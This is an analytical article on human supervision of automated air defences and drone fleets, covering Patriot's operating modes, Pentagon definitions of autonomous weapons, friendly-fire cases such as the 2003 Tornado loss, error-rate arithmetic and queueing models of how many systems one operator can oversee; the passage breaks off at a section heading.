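# Human supervision of many autonomous sensors and weapons, and the design of emergency overrides

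## What it means to supervise autonomous sensors and weapons

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. The US Army first fielded it in January 1984. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a small crew sits at consoles. The crew mostly monitors a computer's interpretation of the radar signals and decides whether to intervene, rather than aiming missiles by hand.

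An engagement begins when the radar detects an object. The computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity, and classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew sees the object on a map display as a symbol colored green for friendly, amber for unknown or red for hostile. The identity is based partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If the track stays unknown, the crew can call up its flight history or check other sources, such as radar aircraft. The battery then either launches a missile or holds fire.

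Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides this work between two people. A tactical control officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, while a tactical control assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. For a ballistic missile attack, he allots 20 seconds to detection, 10 to 60 seconds to checking and identification, and 20 seconds to choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile. The total ranges from 50 to 100 seconds because the time for checking and identification varies, and this is the only step where people do the work. The figures are a student's estimates from open sources, so they are useful as a general outline of the process but not much more.

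### Two modes, two defaults

The crew can run this sequence in either of two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but no missile launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system launches the missile unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of both modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

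Both modes use the same radar, screens and missile, but they differ in what happens when the crew does nothing, whether because they are distracted, unsure or still arguing about what the track is. The system then fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, where the crew's hesitation may let a real attacker through.

Researchers who study people and automation call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. A bank uses consent when it asks a customer to confirm each payment, and exception when it pays a bill every month until the customer cancels. Management by consent is slower and leaves more of the thinking to the person, as Bertuccelli notes of Patriot. Management by exception is quicker and gives the crew less work, at least as long as the machine is right.

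One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's second mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where little besides warheads flies and a commander would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly fighters and occasional tracks that fit no category. Hawley and his colleagues concluded from their early studies that its engagement logic was too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode.

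That changed when Patriot crews had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The steps of such an engagement are too many and too fast for a person to take part in each, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting that mode far too much. He would still keep it, because he thinks a high level of automation is plainly necessary against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive than a crew can deal with one at a time. He also thinks an operator who restrains the system too tightly is a danger. He objects that the choice is nearly all or nothing, because once a crew has selected automatic, it has few points at which it can influence the computer's reasoning short of stopping the engagement.

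### In, on and out of the loop

The crew's job is a form of supervisory control, in which a machine runs by itself while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. Bertuccelli compares Patriot operators to air traffic controllers and nuclear power station staff, who must keep track of something they don't directly control and respond quickly and precisely to a rare event.

Military writers more often describe supervision in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage a target until a person authorises it, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself unless a person stops it, as in Patriot's automatic mode. An override is a human command that stops, blocks or reverses what the machine is doing or is about to do. With the human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to give that command.

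Hawley treats "on the loop" as another term for supervisory control. Bertuccelli applies the idea more widely, to Patriot in both modes. This is reasonable, because even a crew that must authorise every shot sees only the tracks that the computer has built and labelled. The crew makes the decision, mostly on the basis of information from the computer.

These three positions describe what a person can do, but not whether the person will do it. Hawley writes that developers and commanders have claimed to keep "positive human control" over automated air defences when that meant little more than having someone at the console, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If he is right, a battery can move from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without anyone changing its settings. A drone that loses its radio link also moves "out of the loop", because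 its operator can no longer intervene.

### The Pentagon's definitions

American policy uses slightly different definitions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines selecting a target as identifying a particular object or group for engagement. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

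The directive explicitly includes operator-supervised systems in the autonomous category, although in ordinary speech a supervised machine is less than autonomous. Its test is whether the weapon needs a person after activation, so having a stop button doesn't change the classification. Patriot in automatic mode, for example, is autonomous because it will fire with no further input, and supervised because its crew can halt the engagement.

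The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, pairs semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and autonomous ones with "out of the loop". It contrasts the last two, but the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. This difference affects factual claims. The primer describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, which can be true only of weapons that nobody supervises. By the directive's wording, the Army has had an autonomous weapon system in service since 1984. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people cannot intervene, and calls Patriot's automatic mode "near-autonomous". When people disagree about whether a country has autonomous weapons, it helps to check first which meaning each is using.

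The directive's remaining category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. An operator who sends drones against a column she has seen on a screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends the same drones to look for any tank of a given type in a valley, she is using an autonomous one, since the drones must pick out the individual tanks. The semi-autonomous category also includes some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only what the operator chose. The category again matches "in the loop" only loosely, because a person picks the target but such a missile makes the final identification.

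All this wording dates from January 2023 and may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (now a second title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year after that. The 2023 edition changed little from the previous one. An official in charge of the policy described the changes at the time as "clarifications and refinements", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

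*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a considerable change to the scope of the new text. It argues that the decision to strike is increasingly made by software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones, though people still picture an autonomous weapon as something that flies. The paper would count as an autonomous weapon system any agent that can select and engage targets without a person, including software with no physical body. The directive's definition is already based on function, as the paper acknowledges. But the directive also exempts systems that are not weapon systems, which might well include a program that ranks targets for someone else's missiles. Where shared software directs many drones, supervisors may need to monitor and be able to stop that software rather than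 each drone.

### What people supervise today

Air defence remains the standard case, and the number of incoming objects has grown. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. Warships face the same problem on a smaller scale, with less room around them. Many carry Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that can search for, track and fire at an incoming missile without a separate command for each step. The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences of this sort, which protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

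Sensor towers on the border between the United States and Mexico are an example of supervised sensors without weapons. A tower's radar and cameras detect movement, software sorts people and vehicles from animals, and an agent gets an alert. The directive doesn't cover the towers because they are unarmed. But like a Patriot battery, they use software to reduce a great many raw detections to a few items for a person to judge. A false alarm, which is an alert raised when nothing there warrants one, sends an agent on a wasted trip, while at a missile battery in automatic mode it can lead to an aircraft being shot down.

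Drone groups are the newest case, and the one where claims most exceed practice. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Yet a typical strike with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Several people therefore operate one drone, rather than one person supervising many. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine, and a shared Ukrainian system called Delta tracks whose drone is where. It is hard to say how much further anyone has got. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia's V2U comes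 closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement is more careful and seems safer to rely on.

American plans point towards fewer people per machine. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This would extend the shift from supervision by consent to supervision by exception beyond the defence of a ship or a base to targeting as a whole. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing the present. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous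 Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in October 2026 the Army ordered faster work on autonomous systems, including artillery and missile fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, with fielding by fiscal year 2028.

It is less clear how closely anyone will watch these systems once they are in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the 10 did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. Monitoring a system's performance over months is different from supervising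 a single engagement, but a supervisor depends on that longer-term monitoring to know how often the system is wrong.

Whether putting a person on the loop prevents any harm depends on what goes wrong when an automated defence acts against the wrong target, whether the person can notice the error in time, and whether the stop works once they order it. In March 2003, for example, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. A supervisor may have to notice such an error with a dozen other tracks on the screen and after hours in which nothing happened.

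## How an automated defence comes to fire on the wrong target

### What the law means by "indiscriminate"

The law of war uses the word "indiscriminate" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where they tend to apply it to any weapon that hits something it shouldn't have hit. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits three kinds of indiscriminate attack. The first is an attack that isn't directed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a town without aiming at anything in it. The second uses a weapon or method that can't be directed at such an objective, such as a very inaccurate long-range rocket. The third uses a weapon or method whose effects can't be limited as the Protocol requires. In every case the attack must also be "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without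 distinction".

The Protocol defines attacks to include violence in defence, so the rule covers a missile battery guarding an airfield. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, although it accepts the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

By this definition, an air defence can fire on the wrong target without making an indiscriminate attack. The battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 aimed one missile at one track, which its crew took for a weapon flying at them, and the missile hit the target they chose. It killed allied airmen, and Article 51 protects civilians. The mistake was in identifying the target, which the law handles mainly through a separate duty to take precautions before an attack. A commander would come closer to making an indiscriminate attack if he left an automatic defence switched on where he knew it could not tell airliners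 from attackers. The treaty gives no error rate above which an attack becomes indiscriminate, so a lawyer applying it has to find out how often a system confuses airliners with attackers, and why.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Cove, an Australian Army website, published the fullest public account of the Tornado's loss for crews about to receive a similarly automated missile system. Several things had gone wrong before the aircraft came within range. The battery's digital communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by voice, through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF. The Tornado's crew had checked their IFF as required, but the procedure didn't include sending the aircraft a real query to see whether it answered. The check could therefore miss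 a fault in Mode 4, the encrypted form, and it probably did.

On 23 March 2003 (some accounts give the 22nd) the Tornado was returning from Iraq with a second aircraft. It was following the published airspace rules, and air traffic control had cleared it to land at Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it descended, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

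That label changed what the crew could do. Patriot's job in the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the system had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's own.

The crew queried the track twice by IFF and got no friendly reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired one missile. The missile destroyed the Tornado and killed both airmen three minutes after the computer had classified the track.

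It is not entirely clear how automatic this was. The Cove and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which draws on the Royal Air Force's inquiry, both describe a crew that decided to fire. Hawley writes that commanders afterwards had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing at once. That suggests automatic mode was normal at the time. If the crew did give the order, a human in the loop authorised the wrong shot, and the choice of mode explains less than people usually assume.

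Brookings judges that automation and the speed it brought were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown, but adds that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. These views are hard to reconcile, because the classification rule can't have been enough on its own if one friendly reply would have led the crew to hold fire. The Cove blames a chain of failures, which seems right to me in substance because it identifies several points where the chain could have broken. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path continued. The crew would also have been more likely to override the label if they had known that the Tornado was flying with another aircraft whose IFF worked.

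### Where the errors enter

Patriot's computer classifies a track by comparing its speed, range, height and angle of descent with stored criteria for each kind of threat. In March 2003, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not only those the crews might meet in Iraq. Wide criteria match more kinds of missile but also more aircraft, especially near an airfield, where pilots descend all day. With narrower criteria, an unfamiliar missile might reach the radar without any warning to the crew. For each war, somebody has to judge again where to set the limits, based on how bad each mistake would be and how many aircraft will fall within them.

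The Army had reason to know about this weakness before the 2003 losses. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown the engagement logic misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the information never reached operator training or standard procedures. Anecdotal reports also described near misses on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War.

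IFF ought to catch such errors, but it can only confirm a friend. It can't identify an enemy, because a friend may also fail to reply if its transponder is broken or set to the wrong codes, or if the equipment that sends the query is faulty. The crew can't tell from the screen why there was no reply.

A track that doesn't respond to IFF may still be much more likely to be friendly than hostile. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The true IFF failure rate isn't public, but suppose, as an illustration, that IFF failed on 1 percent of friendly sorties. There would then be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so about 45 of every 46 silent tracks would be friendly. The crew would need other evidence before treating a silent track as hostile, such as its flight path, although the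 Tornado's flight path was misleading too.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war. It had already done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it thoroughly.

Commanders choose the default for tracks that remain unidentified. Under the order "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, so an unknown counts as hostile. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. The battery that fired on the Tornado was under weapons tight, but the order gave little protection because the classification criteria and rules of engagement were together broad enough for the Tornado to count as hostile. The Cove argues that commanders should have adjusted the battery's rules to its lack of communications. This seems sensible, since a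 crew cut off from other people's radar has much less information for deciding what is hostile.

### A radar that points the wrong way

Classification and IFF both depend on the radar locating the object correctly. The loss of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shows what can happen when the location is wrong. On 8 January 2020, the flight left Tehran for Kyiv a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, while Iran was expecting retaliation. An air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

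Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the first error to the unit's radar. After moving the vehicle, the crew had failed to reset the radar's north reference correctly, so every bearing was off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest from the airport. The operator's screen showed it to the west-southwest and flying northeast towards the capital, as an attacking missile might.

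An error that rotates the whole radar picture is difficult to spot from inside the vehicle. Each object's distance, height and speed remain correct, and the tracks keep their proper positions relative to one another because they all turn by the same angle. The operator can therefore study the picture carefully and find nothing inconsistent. To discover the error, he needs a direction known by some other means, such as the true bearing of the airport or a plot from another radar.

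The investigators wrote that the operator tried to report the target to his command centre, that the message didn't get through, and that he fired without the permission his orders required. So here too a person chose to fire, after a bad measurement and a failed communications link. This account calls for some caution because it comes from Iran, whose forces killed the passengers. Canada, which had many citizens and residents on board, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but concluded that Iran had not properly explained the failures that led to it.

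### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol in the 2003 Iraq war was largely automatic, as defence against heavy missile attack would require, and that this was a poor match for the conditions crews faced. The coalition deployed up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four other countries. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. On missile defence alone, it called Patriot's performance a substantial success.

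The same batteries were also monitoring many friendly aircraft. The board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, although 41,000 sorties divided by nine missiles gives about 4,600 to 1. Patriot units fired on two of the friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing three people.

This record gives two correct error rates, one per sortie and one per engagement. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. That rate matters to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly home past the batteries, and someone who flew 40 sorties that month ran a risk of about one in 500. But American units made only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were wrong. Hawley uses this figure and calls it unacceptable. It matters to a commander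 who has just heard that a battery is about to fire and wants to know how likely the engagement is to be a mistake.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If errors occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one error in 6,000 sorties to one in 170,000. For the share of engagements that are wrong, it runs from 2 to 52 percent. The record is enough to show that the problem was real, but not to judge whether a later software version with, say, one error in 30,000 sorties is any better.

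The 18 percent is also not a fixed property of Patriot, because it depends on the traffic. Let *F* be the number of friendly flights and *f* the chance that the system engages one of them by mistake. Let *E* be the number of enemy missiles and *d* the chance that it engages each of those. Then

share of engagements that are wrong = *fF* / (*fF* + *dE*).

With *f* at one in 20,500, *F* at 41,000, *d* at 1 and *E* at nine, this gives 2/11, or 18 percent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and nothing else had changed, it would have been 2/902, or about 0.2 percent. The machine would have been no better at recognising aircraft and would have killed just as many friendly airmen, but nearly every launch would have been justified. A rule that looks sensible to people planning for a massed attack can therefore become dangerous when the attack is small. With the same settings, any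 given launch becomes more likely to be a mistake as the battery's own side wins control of the air.

### Rare errors and many chances

The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. As a rough illustration, multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 fire units gives about 2.5 million. This overcounts because no battery could see the whole theatre, but it also undercounts because a radar looks at each aircraft many times.

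With so many chances, even a very reliable system is likely to make a mistake. If each observation has a probability *p* of producing a wrong engagement, the chance of getting through *n* observations without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If the error rate is one in a million and there are three million observations, *np* is 3 and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 95 percent. The expected number is three. The coalition should therefore expect to lose aircraft to a system that is 99.9999 percent reliable per observation.

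By the same calculation, testers would need about three million observations without a single failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate of such errors is below one in a million. It would be hard to collect that many in exercises with real aircraft. A simulator could run enough trials, but only of situations its programmers thought to include. The tests would also have to involve the crew. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), written after several more years of work on Patriot, Hawley argues that the Army should test the crewed system in its organisational setting, because testing the hardware alone gives a biased picture of how the whole system will perform.

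These calculations treat each observation as independent, which isn't quite right. A Tornado with a dead transponder will fail to answer every radar query, so a thousand observations of that aircraft aren't independent. Errors will therefore come in clusters. Many days may pass without one, and then a single faulty aircraft or wrong setting may mislead every battery that encounters it.

### When the safeguards fail together

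Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition disables or misleads several systems at once. This matters because a designer who adds a second safeguard usually hopes the two will rarely fail together.

Suppose that a defence has two separate ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, corrects this by assuming that some fraction of each channel's failures, written β (beta), comes from a cause that takes out both. The chance of a joint failure becomes

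β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 5 percent, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is just under one in a million. Joint failure is therefore about fifty times likelier than it would be if the channels failed independently, even though 95 percent of each channel's failures are unrelated to the other channel.

Because channels can fail from a shared cause, money is usually better spent on making them different from each other than on adding identical ones or making each more reliable. If failures were independent, a third identical channel would reduce the chance of total failure to one in a billion. In the simple beta-factor model, the chance stays at about 50 in a million because the shared cause disables the third channel too. Making the two original channels twice as reliable halves their joint failure rate in this model, but would cut it by three quarters if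 failures were independent.

The Tornado case only partly fits the model. Its two forms of IFF failed for separate reasons, one in the aircraft and the other in the battery, and one safeguard was already gone before the aircraft took off because the Mode 1 codes were missing. The missing communications equipment was much closer to a common cause. With it, the battery's crew could have seen what other forces had identified, overlaid the airspace rules on their radar picture, and perhaps learned that the Tornado was one of a pair. They lost all of this because one shipment hadn't arrived. The Defense Science Board found a similar weakness throughout the theatre. A battery could be "very much alone" because links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were poor, as was the ability to match tracks from different sensors.

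Adding more batteries doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. Two Patriots that apply the same criteria to the same descending object will probably show the same symbol. An operator whose main evidence is that symbol is formally a second safeguard, but his errors and the computer's have a common source, so β for operator and computer may be far above 5 percent.

The Defense Science Board later recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. This is a good idea in principle because an aircraft's position inside a corridor doesn't depend on a working transponder. But the Tornado was already following the published airspace rules, and the battery's crew had no display of them, so a corridor helps only if the battery receives the map. The board also wanted operators to have more control. By the time Brookings described the Army's instructions, they required manual mode for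 engaging aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, while crews typically still engaged ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. These instructions would protect an aircraft that the computer had correctly labelled as one, but it had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. On their own, the instructions would not have moved either engagement into manual mode.

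### Who shot down the F-15s over Kuwait?

Shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait. All six crew ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the command that runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and left the cause to an investigation. Jennings (2026) pointed out in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* that neither government said which Kuwaiti unit had fired. The term "air defences" can include fighters, although it suggests ground-based missiles to most readers, and since 2003 it has been natural to suspect Patriot whenever a friendly aircraft falls near one.

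On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the loss to the dangers of automated weapons. It claimed a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, and compared the case with the 2003 shootdowns and with USS Gettysburg's downing of a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The Gettysburg comparison is loose, because the command investigation into the ship found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

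There was already good reason to doubt the consensus. Two days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported, citing three people familiar with the initial accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft. New Lines mentioned this report but set it aside. The military news site TWZ could not confirm the report, but noted in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* that the visible damage to one of the F-15s made a series of air-to-air engagements plausible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. All these sources are unnamed, and some may be the same people. Janes, a defence publisher, says the claim that a single fighter shot down all three aircraft is uncorroborated.

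On this evidence, I think the piloted fighter is much more likely than a Patriot to have shot down the three aircraft, but the official record doesn't settle it. The latest official description is in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October. It still lists the aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait, citing CENTCOM's announcement of 2 March, and doesn't identify the shooter. For now, the case shouldn't be counted as an automated weapon firing on the wrong target. Even proof that a Patriot had fired wouldn't show which mode it was in or what its crew had seen.

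Having a pilot does not rule out the kind of failure that killed the Tornado's crew either. In 2003 an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile system. New Lines did raise the useful question of whether all three F-15s in Kuwait failed to answer an IFF query. If a transponder fails on one flight in 100, three independent failures would occur together about once in a million. A shared cause is much more likely, such as the wrong codes for the day, a fault in the shooter's own equipment, or a shooter who never sent the query. Any of these could have misled a fighter pilot as easily as a Patriot crew.

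## How many systems one operator can supervise

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was watching a single battery. Under plans for drones and sensor networks, one person would watch many systems, any of which might suddenly need attention. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2019 that military drones needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. By then, one mission commander had supervised several cooperating aircraft in DARPA's CODE program, even in trials without communications or GPS. The number of systems one person can supervise depends on how often each system needs a person, how long the person takes, and how much harm a delay does.

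### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of systems one operator can handle at an acceptable level of performance. Robotics researchers estimate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a system performs acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. Once the operator has dealt with it, she has 120 seconds free, which is enough for six more drones at 20 seconds each. By the time she finishes with the last of them, the original drone needs her again. She can therefore handle seven:

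FO = NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that this formula assumes no two drones need help at the same moment, the operator is never idle while a drone needs her, and she always turns to the right one. Seven is therefore the number of drones a perfect operator could manage if their requests were perfectly spaced.

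Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that drones spend waiting (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds before every interaction, fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1, or four. Cummings and Mitchell include in WT the delays that occur because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that this one needs attention. They count the time she takes to work out what is wrong and decide what to do as interaction time, although the drone is waiting then too. She spends part of this time remembering what the drone was doing. They could not measure that part separately, because mouse clicks show when an operator turns to a drone but not when she has understood its situation.

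The correction is rough because it counts some of the operator's working time twice. If a drone waits because nobody has noticed it, her time is wasted, but if it waits behind another drone, she is working, and the same seconds count as interaction for one drone and waiting for the other. With four drones in the example, she works for only 80 seconds of every 160, and could take on a fifth if somewhat longer waits were acceptable. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction, but the limit holds only for the amount of waiting assumed in the calculation.

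Neglect time is also hard to apply to weapons. A missile battery in automatic mode may run for a week without a mistake. With a neglect time of one week and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the formula gives a limit of about 30,000 batteries per person. Someone supervising that many would have almost no chance of catching a bad engagement, which develops within minutes. The useful limit for weapons is the number of planned engagements a person can check in time, however rarely the machines need help.

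### Problems that nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were student reserve officers or serving military personnel. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their own routes, while the operator watched their progress and changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and the other with 13.

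Three subjects used each of four versions of a scheduling aid. The simplest was a table of times and targets. Another showed the same information as a timeline, and a third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Problems that the operator had not noticed caused the most delay, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for solving a problem and 35 seconds for waiting behind another drone. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest cut for the version that fired by itself.

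People whose aid made suggestions had particular trouble in the harder session. They spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and missed drones that needed attention. Following a suggestion could also remove one conflict and create another. Only three people used each version, so a repeat of the experiment might well rank the aids differently. The finding that people failed to notice a large share of problems is better supported, because that share did not differ significantly between versions.

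### The operator as a queue

Requests rarely arrive at regular intervals, even when the operator notices each one immediately. Nehme and Cummings describe the operator as the only server in a queue, with the systems that need help as the customers.

Suppose one person supervises 20 systems. Each asks for help once in five minutes on average, at random moments, and each request takes 12 seconds on average. A request then arrives every 15 seconds, so the operator is busy 80 percent of the time. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait is

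W = ρs/(1 − ρ),

where ρ (rho) is the fraction of time the operator is busy and s is the average time per request. With ρ at 0.8 and s at 12 seconds, the wait is 48 seconds. Adding four more systems raises ρ to 0.96 and the wait to 288 seconds, or nearly five minutes. With 25 systems, requests arrive as fast as the operator can deal with them, and the queue grows without limit.

Going from 20 to 24 systems gives an operator 20 percent more work, but requests wait six times as long. Her idle time falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, and she needs that time to clear the queue after several requests arrive together.

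| Systems | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute | Average wait if a waiting system makes no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 8 s | 2% | 6 s |
| 17 | 68% | 26 s | 14% | 15 s |
| 20 | 80% | 48 s | 29% | 21 s |
| 24 | 96% | 288 s | 79% | 34 s |

The last column shows how much the results depend on whether a system keeps producing new requests while it waits. At 24 systems, the standard model has an average of 24 requests outstanding, which is possible only if waiting systems do produce more. A sensor tower does this, because each person or vehicle it detects is another item to judge. If the systems are instead drones that hover until someone tells them what to do, the average wait at 24 drones is only 34 seconds, but work is lost because about three of them are stopped at any moment. A planner has to know which case applies before using a queue model.

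The model also assumes that requests are independent, that the operator takes them in order of arrival, and that most are short and a few are very long. If every request took exactly 12 seconds, the waits in the third column would be half as long. The model further assumes that the operator notices each request immediately, which Cummings and Mitchell's subjects did not, and works at the same speed however busy she is. Cummings and Mitchell cite several experiments, including one by Cummings and Guerlain, in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, staying within that limit would mean supervising at most 17 systems. The simple fan-out formula, with a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 12, gives 26.

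For a weapon, long waits matter more than the average wait. With 20 systems, 29 percent of requests wait more than a minute, which is about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide on the Tornado. The operator can shorten the wait for urgent requests by taking them first. If one request in ten is urgent, and she turns to it as soon as she finishes her current task, urgent requests wait about 10 seconds on average and the others about 52. But she has to know which requests are urgent before she opens them, and the labels can be wrong. The Tornado's track was mislabeled and would have gone to the front of the queue.

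### From one drone to twelve missiles

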